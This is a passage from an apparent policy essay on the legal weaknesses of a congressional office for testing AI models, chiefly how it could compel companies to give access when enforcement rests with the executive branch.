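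An office inside Congress, like the CBO, would be outside the president's control. But under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so the office couldn't compel a company to hand over a model. Congress could require companies by statute to give access, but the Justice Department or another executive agency would have to enforce the requirement. Britain doesn't have this constitutional problem, and Parliament could give such powers to an office that answers to it. But most of the companies that office would need to examine are American, and they could keep their unreleased models in the United States.

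Access is therefore the weakest point of the design. Suppose a company that the president likes refuses to let the congressional office test its next model. The office can publish the refusal on the due date, and a committee can subpoena the model, but the company may release it before a court rules. If the Justice Department chooses not to enforce the access law, the president has blocked the test without firing anyone or seeing a draft.
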